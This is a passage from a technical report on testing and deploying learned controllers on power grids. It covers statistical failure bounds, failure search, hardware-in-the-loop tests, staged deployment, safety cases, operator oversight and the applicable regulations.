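The learned controller also used 7 to 14 times less power than the central one. For these faults the improvement is large, but several features of the test limit what it shows about others:

- The three new faults differ from the training faults only in location. The type of fault is the same, and all the test clearing times lie inside the training range of 0.10 to 0.40 seconds.
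- The model has 34 lines and therefore 68 line ends at which such a fault can occur. The test covers eight of them. With three clearing times, ten load levels and any one line already out, the full list would have about 71,000 cases.
- A trial counts as stabilised once every generator stays within 0.01 per unit of nominal speed for 20 steps of 10 milliseconds. That is 0.6 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, for 0.2 seconds. An oscillation at 0.2 Hz with an amplitude of 1 Hz stays inside this band for about a second at each zero crossing, so it could pass.
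- The researchers recompute each generator's two neighbours from the network as it is after the fault. In the field, the controller would have to learn at once which line had opened.

If the trials had been random and independent, success in all 24 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. For the nine trials at the three new locations, the upper limit would be 28%.

### How many random trials a claim needs

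These percentages come from a short calculation. If a controller fails in a share p of all trials, the chance that n independent trials contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The exact formula is preferable for small n. The nine-bus study's 500 episodes give a bound of 0.6%, and supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 47,000 trials.

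Operators will want to know the failure rate per year. On a grid with 20 faults of the tested kind a year, a bound of 0.6% per fault still allows a failure about every eight years, while a bound of 0.01% allows one every 500 years.

Simulations with RMS models take a moderate amount of computing time. *Online Neural Dynamics Forecasting for power system security* (Karacelebi and Cremer, 2025) reports average times per simulation of 12 seconds for a 46-bus system and 69 seconds for a 2,000-bus model of Texas. At that speed, 30,000 runs of the Texas model would take 24 days on one processor, or about six hours on a hundred.

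The n in the formula is the number of independent trials, and the steps within an episode are not independent, because the load at each step starts from the load at the step before. Each nine-bus agent went through 10,000 steps, which would give a bound of 0.03% if every step counted as a trial. If one load sequence in 200 makes the agent fail, a test of 500 sequences has an 8% chance of including none of these, whether each sequence has 20 steps or 2,000. Testing five agents on the same 500 sequences doesn't produce 2,500 independent trials either.

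The bound also applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled. In the nine-bus study, the three loads vary independently. Under the published probabilities, all three jump upwards at the same step in about one episode in 500, so each agent encountered this case roughly once. On a real grid, however, a sudden drop in wind or a cold evening can raise net demand everywhere at once.

Combining proofs with random trials reduces the number of trials needed. If a certificate covers 99.9% of the faults in the distribution, the evaluator needs random trials only from the remaining 0.1%. If 300 of those trials produce no failure, the evaluator can claim a failure rate below 1% for the uncovered faults and below one in 100,000 overall. Random sampling alone would need 300,000 trials to support the overall claim. The calculation requires the certificate's model to be right and good data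 on how often the uncovered faults occur.

### Detecting a shift in conditions

A bound established with last year's load patterns may not hold after a new wind farm or data centre connects. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for such shifts. The test examines a batch of new operating conditions without simulating them, and raises an alarm if the share that would be unstable appears to exceed a tolerance.

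A neural network trained on simulated trajectories maps each condition to a point in a small space, where stable and unstable cases form different patterns. The test then measures how far the pattern of a new batch lies from a reference mixture of stable and unstable cases. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most about 10% of safe batches exceed it.

The test used 12,852 simulated cases from the 39-bus grid, with a tolerance of 5% unstable cases. The false alarms in the table come from batches with no unstable cases, and the missed alarms come from batches in which 20% of the cases were unstable.

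| Test | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 10% | 1% |
| Same network, trained only to reproduce trajectories | 11% | 0% |
| Comparison of the raw conditions | 1% | 18% |
| Classifier that predicts stability case by case | 100% | 0% |

The 1% is the share of badly unstable batches that go unnoticed, not the share of individual unstable cases that the method would miss. In those batches, the share of unstable cases was four times the tolerated 5%, and a batch just above 5% would be much harder to detect.

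The method assumes that stable and unstable cases each look as they did in training and that only their proportions change. Zheng and colleagues created the shift on the 39-bus data by changing only those proportions, so the assumption was guaranteed to hold. A new type of converter could make it false. Zheng and colleagues also show two systems that produce identical training data, but after a shift one is within the tolerance and the other is outside it. No one could tell from those data alone which system is safe.

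They recommend simulating the new conditions and counting the failures wherever this is practical, which it often is. To tell a 5% failure rate from a 20% one, one can simulate 50 random cases and raise an alarm if six or more are unstable. This keeps the rates of false alarms and missed alarms below 5%, and takes about ten minutes on the 46-bus system. But a 5% tolerance for failures is very loose for a grid, and either method would need far larger batches to detect a rise from one failure in 10,000 to two.

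### Searching for failures

Unlike random sampling, a search can use how narrowly each run passes to choose the next test. Suppose a run has a robustness of 0.12 Hz with a clearing time of 0.15 seconds, and 0.03 Hz with 0.20 seconds. A straight line through both values reaches zero at about 0.217 seconds, so the search next tries a time slightly longer than that. An optimiser can vary loads, fault locations and line outages together in the same way. An adversarial search found the few starting states from which Damare and colleagues' neural voltage controller broke its limit.

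The failures that a search finds show what to fix, but they do not give a failure rate, because the cases are not a random sample. After retraining, the evaluator should search again and draw new random trials.

Testing steadily more severe disturbances is a poor way to search for failures. In *Predicting the Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids Using Machine Learning*, Nauck, Büttner and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 synthetic grids with 70 to 80 buses each. For every bus, they drew 1,000 random states that the grid might be in after a fault there, and counted how many kept all voltages and frequencies within ride-through limits. In detailed examples from a standard test grid, some states with a large power imbalance recovered while others with a smaller one did not. A short list of the most severe faults would have missed the states that failed despite a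 smaller imbalance.

These simulations took about 50 processor hours per grid, so Nauck and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict every bus's share of successful runs in under a second from the grid's layout and data on each bus and line. An evaluator can then simulate the buses with the lowest predictions first. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.98 on new synthetic grids and 0.93 on the standard test grid, which had only 72 buses to rank. Models that weren't given the layout reached about 0.75 on the synthetic grids.

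The study does not report a missed-instability rate, and a rank correlation cannot replace it. The correlation is averaged over all buses, so it can be very high even if the model ranks one of the ten most dangerous buses near the bottom. To catch such misses, some simulations should test randomly chosen cases that the model ranks as safe. If 300 of these cases produce no failure, the failure rate in that group is below 1%.

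The predicted shares can rank buses, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often real faults would cause a failure. The researchers drew voltages anywhere between zero and nominal, so only about half of the sampled states on the synthetic grids stayed within limits. The simulated inverters used conventional droop control, and a learned controller may fail at different buses. The ranking model would therefore need training data from simulations with that controller.

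Another way to save time is to stop each simulation early and predict the rest. Karacelebi and Cremer built a forecaster for control rooms that could do this. It fits a small neural differential equation to the first few seconds of measurements after a fault, extrapolates about 16 seconds ahead and checks the result against security limits. It moves to a new window of measurements every 3.85 seconds. They compared it with an ordinary neural network on 1,000 cases from the 46-bus system, 61% of which were insecure.

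| Method | Insecure cases missed | False alarms among secure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| Forecaster, first window | 1.6% | 12.9% |
| Forecaster, second window | 1% | 1.0% |
| Forecaster, third window | 1% | 0.5% |

(The detection rate of 98.8% that they give for the first window implies 1.2% missed, so one of the two figures is slightly wrong.)

If the screen overlooks a share m of the failures, n trials without a detected failure bound the true rate at 3/(n(1 − m)). A miss rate of 1.6% barely changes the bound from 3/n, and a rate of 17.1% raises it to 3.6/n. This assumes that the screen overlooks the learned controller's failures no more often than those in its own test data, which an evaluator should check by running some of the "secure" cases to the end. Cascades are the most likely exception. In one of Karacelebi and Cremer's simulations, a line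 overloaded after the fault and the grid split about seven seconds later, which could not be predicted at the time of the first forecast.

### Detailed models and hardware

Suppose an evaluator runs 30,000 simulations in an RMS model and repeats 300 of them, chosen at random, in an EMT model, and none fail. The failure rate in the RMS model is then below one in 10,000. But a run that passes in the RMS model can fail in the EMT model, and the 300 repeats show only that fewer than 1% of runs do so. The tests therefore support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate in the EMT model, and another million RMS runs would not lower it.

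Repeats chosen for their narrow margins are more likely to expose a failure, but they don't count towards the 300. To support a claim much below 1%, the evaluator needs more EMT runs or a physical reason why the two models must agree on the faults in question.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with the real device. In the basic version, the controller runs on its own hardware while a simulator calculates the grid's response in real time and sends it measurements. In the power version, an amplifier also applies the simulated voltage to a real inverter, and the simulator reads back the inverter's current. The inverter model that Nauck and colleagues used had been checked against measurements from a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory. This supports the model but does not test any learned controller.

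Hardware tests mainly add realistic timing. Al-Refai and colleagues report that each of their networks computes a command in 0.06 milliseconds, well within a control cycle of 10 milliseconds. They compare this with the 33 milliseconds that a measurement standard allows at 60 reports per second. But that allowance applies to the measuring device, so a compliant device may deliver data more than three control cycles old, and they describe no such delay in their simulation. They leave communication delays, lost messages and corrupted measurements to future work. A hardware test can impose all three, and can also freeze a sensor or restart the controller during a fault.

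Hardware runs take as long as the events they reproduce. For the ten-minute frequency property, 30,000 runs would take 208 days of continuous testing. A laboratory can realistically run a few hundred, so the evaluator should select the cases with the narrowest margins, at least one case of each fault type, and some cases of ordinary operation.

The evaluator should also simulate each hardware run. If the measured and simulated frequencies differ by up to 0.05 Hz, simulated passes with a margin below 0.05 Hz are unreliable, and the evaluator has to re-examine them. The amplifier adds its own delay and can cause an oscillation that would not occur on a grid. Running a conventional inverter with known behaviour on the same rig first helps to show whether an oscillation comes from the amplifier or from the controller under test.

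### Several learned components on one grid

A controller that passes tests when used alone may fail once many sites use it, as in the earlier example of two inverters that correct the same voltage. Al-Refai and colleagues mention a physical case from earlier work on federated control, in which controllers generalised better when a moderate share of the generators used them. Performance fell as that share grew, so full distributed control was not achievable.

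Operators' decisions can also interact. RAND, a US research organisation, describes "thousands of simulations of a working power grid" in which performance slipped as more operators used AI. The underlying working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), describes a more modest simulation of a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for their customers. The game's score, called social welfare, is the benefit of consumption minus the cost of generation and a large penalty for any mismatch between generation and consumption.

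At each of 1,000 iterations, one randomly chosen operator may change how much it generates or consumes. It picks option a with a probability proportional to

e^(T·u(a))

where u(a) is the operator's payoff and T controls how strongly it favours the best option. Bad options are unlikely but possible. Operators with AI choose from every possible level, and those without it only from levels near their current one.

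The researchers ran 50 simulations for each mix of operators. With one or three AI users on each side of the market, welfare rose and stayed near its maximum of about zero. With six or more on each side, a growing number of runs fell towards a much lower level (about −4.5 million in the baseline runs), and none recovered. An operator with the full menu occasionally made a very large mistake that the next operators could not offset. When AI users also had to stay near their current level, the runs settled at about −970,000. This restriction avoids the collapse, but the result is worse than the −15,000 reached with few AI users.

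These results are a reason to test interaction, but they don't locate a threshold on any real grid. The model omits frequency, voltage dynamics and protection. The decline appeared for only one of the four AI capabilities modelled, and it depends on operators choosing at random from a wide menu, which is not how a real optimiser would choose. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published model they built on, and their paper has not been formally peer reviewed. Their proposed remedy, restricting how far a single decision can move, resembles a ramp limit and is sensible on other grounds.

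An evaluator can test how learned controllers interact by repeating the same random faults in a dynamic model with the controller at one site, at half of the sites and at all of them. One series of runs should use identical weights at every site, because a flaw in the controller then acts at all of them at once.

### A one-page reporting template

Every row needs either a result or the words "not tested".

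| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Component | Version of the weights; what it may command and how often; filter and fallback in use |
| Stability property | Formula, measured quantities and their locations, limits, time horizon, and the rule behind each limit |
| Starting states | Ranges of load, generation and inertia; lines already out of service |
| Disturbances | Types, locations, durations and repetitions; which of them occurred in training |
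| Model | RMS or EMT, time step, delays included, limiters and protection omitted |
| Ordinary days | Dates replayed; share of commands the filter changed; result of the existing control on the same days |
| Required faults | Passes out of total; smallest margin and the fault that caused it |
| Random trials | Distribution; what counts as one independent trial; number of trials and failures; 95% bound per trial and per year |
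| Search | Method and number of runs; worst robustness found; result of new random trials after any retraining |
| Screening | Missed-instability rate, and the data on which someone measured it |
| Detailed model | Number of random and of selected repeats; every case in which the models disagreed |
| Hardware | Device and firmware; delays and sensor faults imposed; largest difference from simulation |
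| Interaction | Shares of sites tested; identical or different weights |
| Known failures | Each unresolved failure, with the conditions that produce it |
| Expiry | Changes that require a new test, such as retraining, a new line or inertia below the tested range |

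## Deployment in stages, the safety case and the rules that apply

An operator can give a learned component authority over a live grid in stages. Earlier tests justify the risk of each new stage, which then provides evidence that those tests could not. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries recommend staged testing for AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. Their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advises operators to start on dedicated test infrastructure, move to realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and only then test in production.

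### Four stages of authority

| Stage | Evidence to enter | Signals to monitor | Condition for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: nothing carries out the commands | Passes in replay and on the required fault list | Missing data, computing time, share of commands that fail a stability check | Any failed check that nobody can explain |
| Advice to an operator | Shadow running through high-load and low-inertia periods; a separate stability check on each recommendation | Share accepted, reasons for rejection, predicted against actual results | Failed checks more frequent than in testing |
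| Action within narrow bounds | Random trials, search and hardware tests; no command within the bounds can break the stability property; a working fallback | Filter corrections, damping, delay, time spent in fallback | Delay or inertia outside the tested range; too many corrections |
| Wider authority | Good responses to real faults; new tests at the wider bounds; reserves that can replace the component | The same, plus the number of sites that use the same weights | Any breach of the property; a change in the grid that the tests did not cover |

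Shadow running exposes bad data and strange commands on ordinary days, but it reveals little about faults. On a grid with 20 faults a year, a three-month trial includes about five. Five good responses are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. As in a replay, the measurements don't react to the commands, so shadow running also can't expose an unstable feedback loop. In the earlier voltage example with gk = 2.2, every command would look sensible despite the instability.

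Advice suits decisions that leave the operator time to think, such as dispatch and switching. For a battery controller that acts many times a second, the operator can only approve the response curve or the conditions in which the controller may run.

In the third stage, the method of limiting a controller's authority affects whether the trial can reveal instability. In the earlier delay example, gain times delay must stay below π/2, or about 1.57, for the loop to be stable. Suppose an engineer halves every command from a controller on a small grid with a delay of 0.2 seconds. This reduces the gain from 10 to 5 and the product from 2.0 to 1.0, so the loop is stable in the trial, but it would oscillate at full authority. A cap on output leaves small commands unchanged, so the oscillation would appear during the trial, but with only a few megawatts. A cap is therefore the better choice for a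 first trial, and an operator who scales commands instead has to repeat the stability tests at every increase.

CISA also recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI control, but leaves owners to choose them. Suppose a learned optimiser issues 288 dispatches a day, and 1% of them needed a fallback solver in testing. That averages about three fallbacks a day. If fallbacks are independent, a threshold of eight or more a day would trigger by chance on about 1% of days, and on about 97% of days if the true rate rose to 5%. Real fallbacks come in clusters, for example during a storm, so the operator should calibrate the threshold on data from shadow running.

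A learned component is simple to withdraw while the grid does not depend on it. Once it has wider authority, withdrawing it disturbs the grid. If 20 batteries that each deliver 50 MW run controllers with the same weights, and an operator disconnects all the batteries after finding a flaw, the grid loses 1,000 MW at once. If the flaw allows it, the operator should instead move the batteries to a conventional controller a few at a time.

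### When earlier evidence expires

After retraining, the results of random trials, fault lists and bound propagation no longer apply. Only guarantees that do not depend on the weights still hold, such as the guarantee for the increasing frequency curve or a reachability certificate that covers any command within the equipment's limits.

A change to the grid can invalidate even these results, without any change to the learned component. Lower inertia reduces the delay that the frequency loop tolerates, and the reachability certificate assumes a particular network and particular disturbances. A new line, a large data centre or different relay settings can also invalidate the results.

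CISA warns that changes to a process can make a model less accurate, and recommends continuously refining models with new operational data. For a controller, this conflicts with the need for test evidence that stays valid. CISA recommends validating updates in simulation before deployment, but a fast controller also needs hardware tests. Running the ten-minute test of the frequency property 300 times takes 50 hours, so engineers who retrained the controller every night could not finish testing one version before the next replaced it.

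Freezing the weights and retraining at planned intervals is more practical. The new version can run in shadow mode while the old one stays in control. If only the weights have changed, the evidence on delays and the output cap remains valid, so the new version can pass through the stages faster.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of a claim, the argument for it, and the evidence the argument relies on. It must explain why the tests the system passed are sufficient, which a list of passed tests does not do. Critics can then challenge that explanation.

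For example, a 200 MW battery with a learned frequency controller enters the third stage with a cap of 20 MW. The grid's largest generator produces 900 MW, and the grid retains at least 25,000 MW s of kinetic energy after losing it. The main claim is that the controller will not cause a breach of the ten-minute frequency property after the loss of any one generator.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | What could make it false |
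|---|---|---|---|
| No single command breaks the RoCoF limit | The worst command reverses the output from +20 to −20 MW, which adds 40 MW to the loss; 940 MW gives 0.94 Hz/s, below the limit of 1 Hz/s | RoCoF calculation; hardware test of the cap | Less inertia than assumed |
| Repeated commands do not build up an oscillation | Gain times delay is below the limit; a monitor detects repeated swings and switches to the fallback | Measured delays, EMT simulations, hardware test of the monitor | Control loops that the model omits |
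| Failures in rare faults are acceptably rare | Random trials bound the failure rate, and a search looks for exceptions | 30,000 RMS trials and 300 random EMT repeats without a failure | **Weakest link:** the real grid behaves differently from the models |
| The fallback takes over in time | It can keep the property from every state in which the switch may happen | Proof for the fallback; 300 random switching tests without a failure | A shared faulty sensor, an empty battery |
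| Operators notice when the assumptions no longer hold | The control room tracks inertia, delay and software version | Alarm tests | A wrong inertia estimate |

The second claim is necessary because a cap does not limit the combined effect of repeated commands. If a controller swings its output at the frequency of a mode with damping ratio ζ, the response grows to about 1/(2ζ) times the response to the same power applied steadily. At 5% damping, that is a factor of ten, so a controller with a 20 MW cap may have the effect of a steady 200 MW.

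The 300 EMT repeats bound the failure rate at about 1%, however many RMS trials succeed. The switching tests put the same bound on the fallback's failure rate. Multiplying the two to claim a rate of one in 10,000 would be valid only if the learned controller and the fallback failed independently. The engineers designed and tested both with the same grid model, so a control loop missing from that model could defeat both. The safety case therefore supports a bound of about 1% per fault, and only for the EMT model. On a grid with 20 faults a year, this would allow a failure every five years.

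Such a rate might be acceptable at 20 MW, where a failure is likely to be small and the other generators can compensate. It would not be acceptable at 200 MW, because reversing the full output adds 400 MW to the loss, and the first supporting claim would then fail for any generator above 600 MW. To widen the bounds, the operator needs field measurements from real faults that agree with the EMT model, and a fallback whose evidence comes from a different model.

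Safety cases can fail because their writers look for evidence that supports the claim. An official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, carried out by people who assumed the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute each claim and have access to failed runs as well as successful ones.

### What operators use in 2026

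Grid operators' documents mostly describe advisory tools. ERCOT, the Texas operator, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that learned decision-support systems can give real-time insights and recommendations to control-room staff, who make the decisions. PJM, which runs the largest grid region in the eastern United States, is cautious about its trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI has great potential but that operators will not realise it overnight, and lists five needs they must meet to deploy the technology and keep it running.

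A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to 2024. Its brochure describes learned tools as a way to manage data overload and reduce operators' mental load. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists early detection of slow voltage instability and of low-current faults among emerging applications. Detection can support an operator or trigger a relay, so an evaluator has to check what happens after a detection. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US energy department is also funding tools for real-time operator support.

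Regulators also lack a full record of where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every AI system in their operations. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, known uses there include outage prediction, inspection, and the analysis of drone images to manage vegetation near power lines. None of these sets a voltage or a generator's output. The inventories may show whether any water utility lets a learned model control pumps or valves, where a sudden change could cause a pressure surge.

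Some learned components are closer to the equipment. CISA reports that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for local tasks, including load balancing and keeping a process in a known safe state. Vendors also build devices that contain models for predicting grid frequency. An operator may therefore already own a learned component without having chosen to deploy one.

The best-known case of closed-loop control is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a system that recommended settings to staff had cut the energy used for cooling at one data centre by 40%. In 2018, Google let a successor control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose settings, which the local control system checked against its own limits before applying them. Staff could turn off AI control at any time.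 Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane later reported savings of 9% and 13% in a trial at two other facilities.

Google reported these figures itself, and its 2018 description may not match what its data centres run in 2026. Moving from advice to action within set limits is still a useful precedent, but it transfers poorly to grid frequency control because operators there have less time to react to a bad setting than the minutes a cooling system's heat capacity gives staff.

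### What operators can and cannot oversee

The main argument for keeping a person in charge is that an operator may know relevant facts that are missing from the model's inputs, so the model cannot allow for them. For example, the operator may know that a crew is working near a line, that a sensor has been unreliable since morning or that a large factory is about to restart. CISA adds that regular involvement keeps operators trained for emergencies, and that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills they need when it fails.

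The main objection is that operators have too little time to intervene. In the Iberian blackout, 22 seconds passed between the first transformer trip and the start of the loss of synchronism. In the earlier example of a 500 MW shortfall, frequency reached its limit in one second. Nobody can diagnose a fault, judge a command and intervene that quickly. CISA recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop, but acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

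Slow decisions can be hard to oversee too. If a grid has 44 generators, like the Hawaiian test system, an operator checking a dispatch every five minutes has under seven seconds per generator. Alarms help only if most of them are real. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is unstable, and a monitor detects 99% of these but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. With 288 recommendations a day, the operator sees about three false alarms a day and a real one every three or four days. After a few weeks, the operator would naturally start to dismiss them all.

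Human judgement also depends on which effects the procedures cover, as the damping measures before the Iberian blackout showed.

For fast controllers, people can do more before a fault than during it. They can choose the bounds, approve each software version, decide which grid conditions permit learned control, and switch to the fallback when a storm approaches. The inverter then has to enforce those decisions automatically. For slow optimisers, an operator can reasonably approve each dispatch if a separate program has checked its stability and highlights what changed since the last one.

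### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a learned optimiser falls into this category depends on what "safety component" means.

A component meets the Act's definition if it has a safety function or if, despite having none, its failure would endanger health, safety or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes these as routes based on purpose and on consequence. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply the second route to a program that optimises combustion in household gas appliances, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines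 On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by describing the program's purpose as efficiency.

The gas appliance falls under the Act's separate rules for products, so the reasoning applied to it may not show that a dispatch optimiser qualifies, even one whose error could black out a city. Recital 55 describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect physical integrity or people, and that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions together.

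There is therefore a strong case for classifying a learned safety filter or load-shedding agent as high-risk. An optimiser that only lowers cost probably falls outside the category, especially if a separate security check stands between it and the generators. A frequency controller is harder to classify. It protects the grid directly, but a grid that relies on it could not function without it, so giving it more authority could take it out of the category if the recital is read literally. The guidelines will not fully settle this, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

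According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, operator oversight does not change a system's risk classification because it does not alter the system's purpose. An advisory tool can therefore also be high-risk.

The duties for this category apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. They include risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. The provider assesses its own compliance. The duties do not specify a damping ratio, a critical clearing time or a fault that the system must survive.

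Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe future retraining in that assessment and remain compliant without a new one, although the new weights still need stability tests.

### Grid rules, security guidance and functional safety

In North America, NERC writes mandatory reliability standards under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC has also published non-binding guidance on AI in real-time operations. Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, reports a July 2026 FERC order for new standards on data centres. It treats AI as an electrical load and does not cover learned controllers.

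Two general standards, MOD-026-2 and MOD-033-3, come closer to the evidence an evaluator needs. They concern validating dynamic models of equipment and of the whole system. ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that monitors compliance, lists both as effective from 1 April 2026 in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). If a learned controller changes how a plant responds to a fault, a model that omits the controller is unlikely to match the measurements.

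IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets numerical targets for how often a safety function may fail. For a function in continuous use, its second-lowest level (SIL 2) allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operation alone would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years, without a failure. The 2010 edition advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Engineers usually base the safety claim on a conventional protective layer rather than on the learned controller.

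A protective layer that shuts equipment down works well for a machine that is safe when it stops. But a battery that disconnects during a frequency drop makes the drop worse, so its protective layer has to keep delivering power, and engineers need evidence that the layer itself is stable. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technologies by how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to them, but it contains no binding requirements.

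| Rule or guidance | Force | Evidence of dynamic stability |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure category | Binding from 2 December 2027 for safety components | Not specified; process, documentation, oversight and general robustness |
| MOD-026-2 and MOD-033-3 | Binding on the companies they cover | Partial; validated dynamic models, with no test specific to learned control |
| New York order | Binding on the state's utilities | None; inventory and policies |
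| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Not specified; testing, security, monitoring and fallback |
| IEC 61508 | Usually through contracts or sector rules | Only if engineers define stability as part of a safety function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative | None |

The EU's rules for operating transmission systems cover dynamic stability, but they make the grid operator responsible for it, and the operator may not know what a vendor's controller contains. The operator can address this in its contract with the vendor. CISA advises buyers to demand details of any AI features, notice from the vendor when a model may act wrongly, and the ability to switch those features off. A contract for a learned controller should also specify the stability property and the grid conditions in which it must hold, and require the tests to be repeated before any new weights are deployed.
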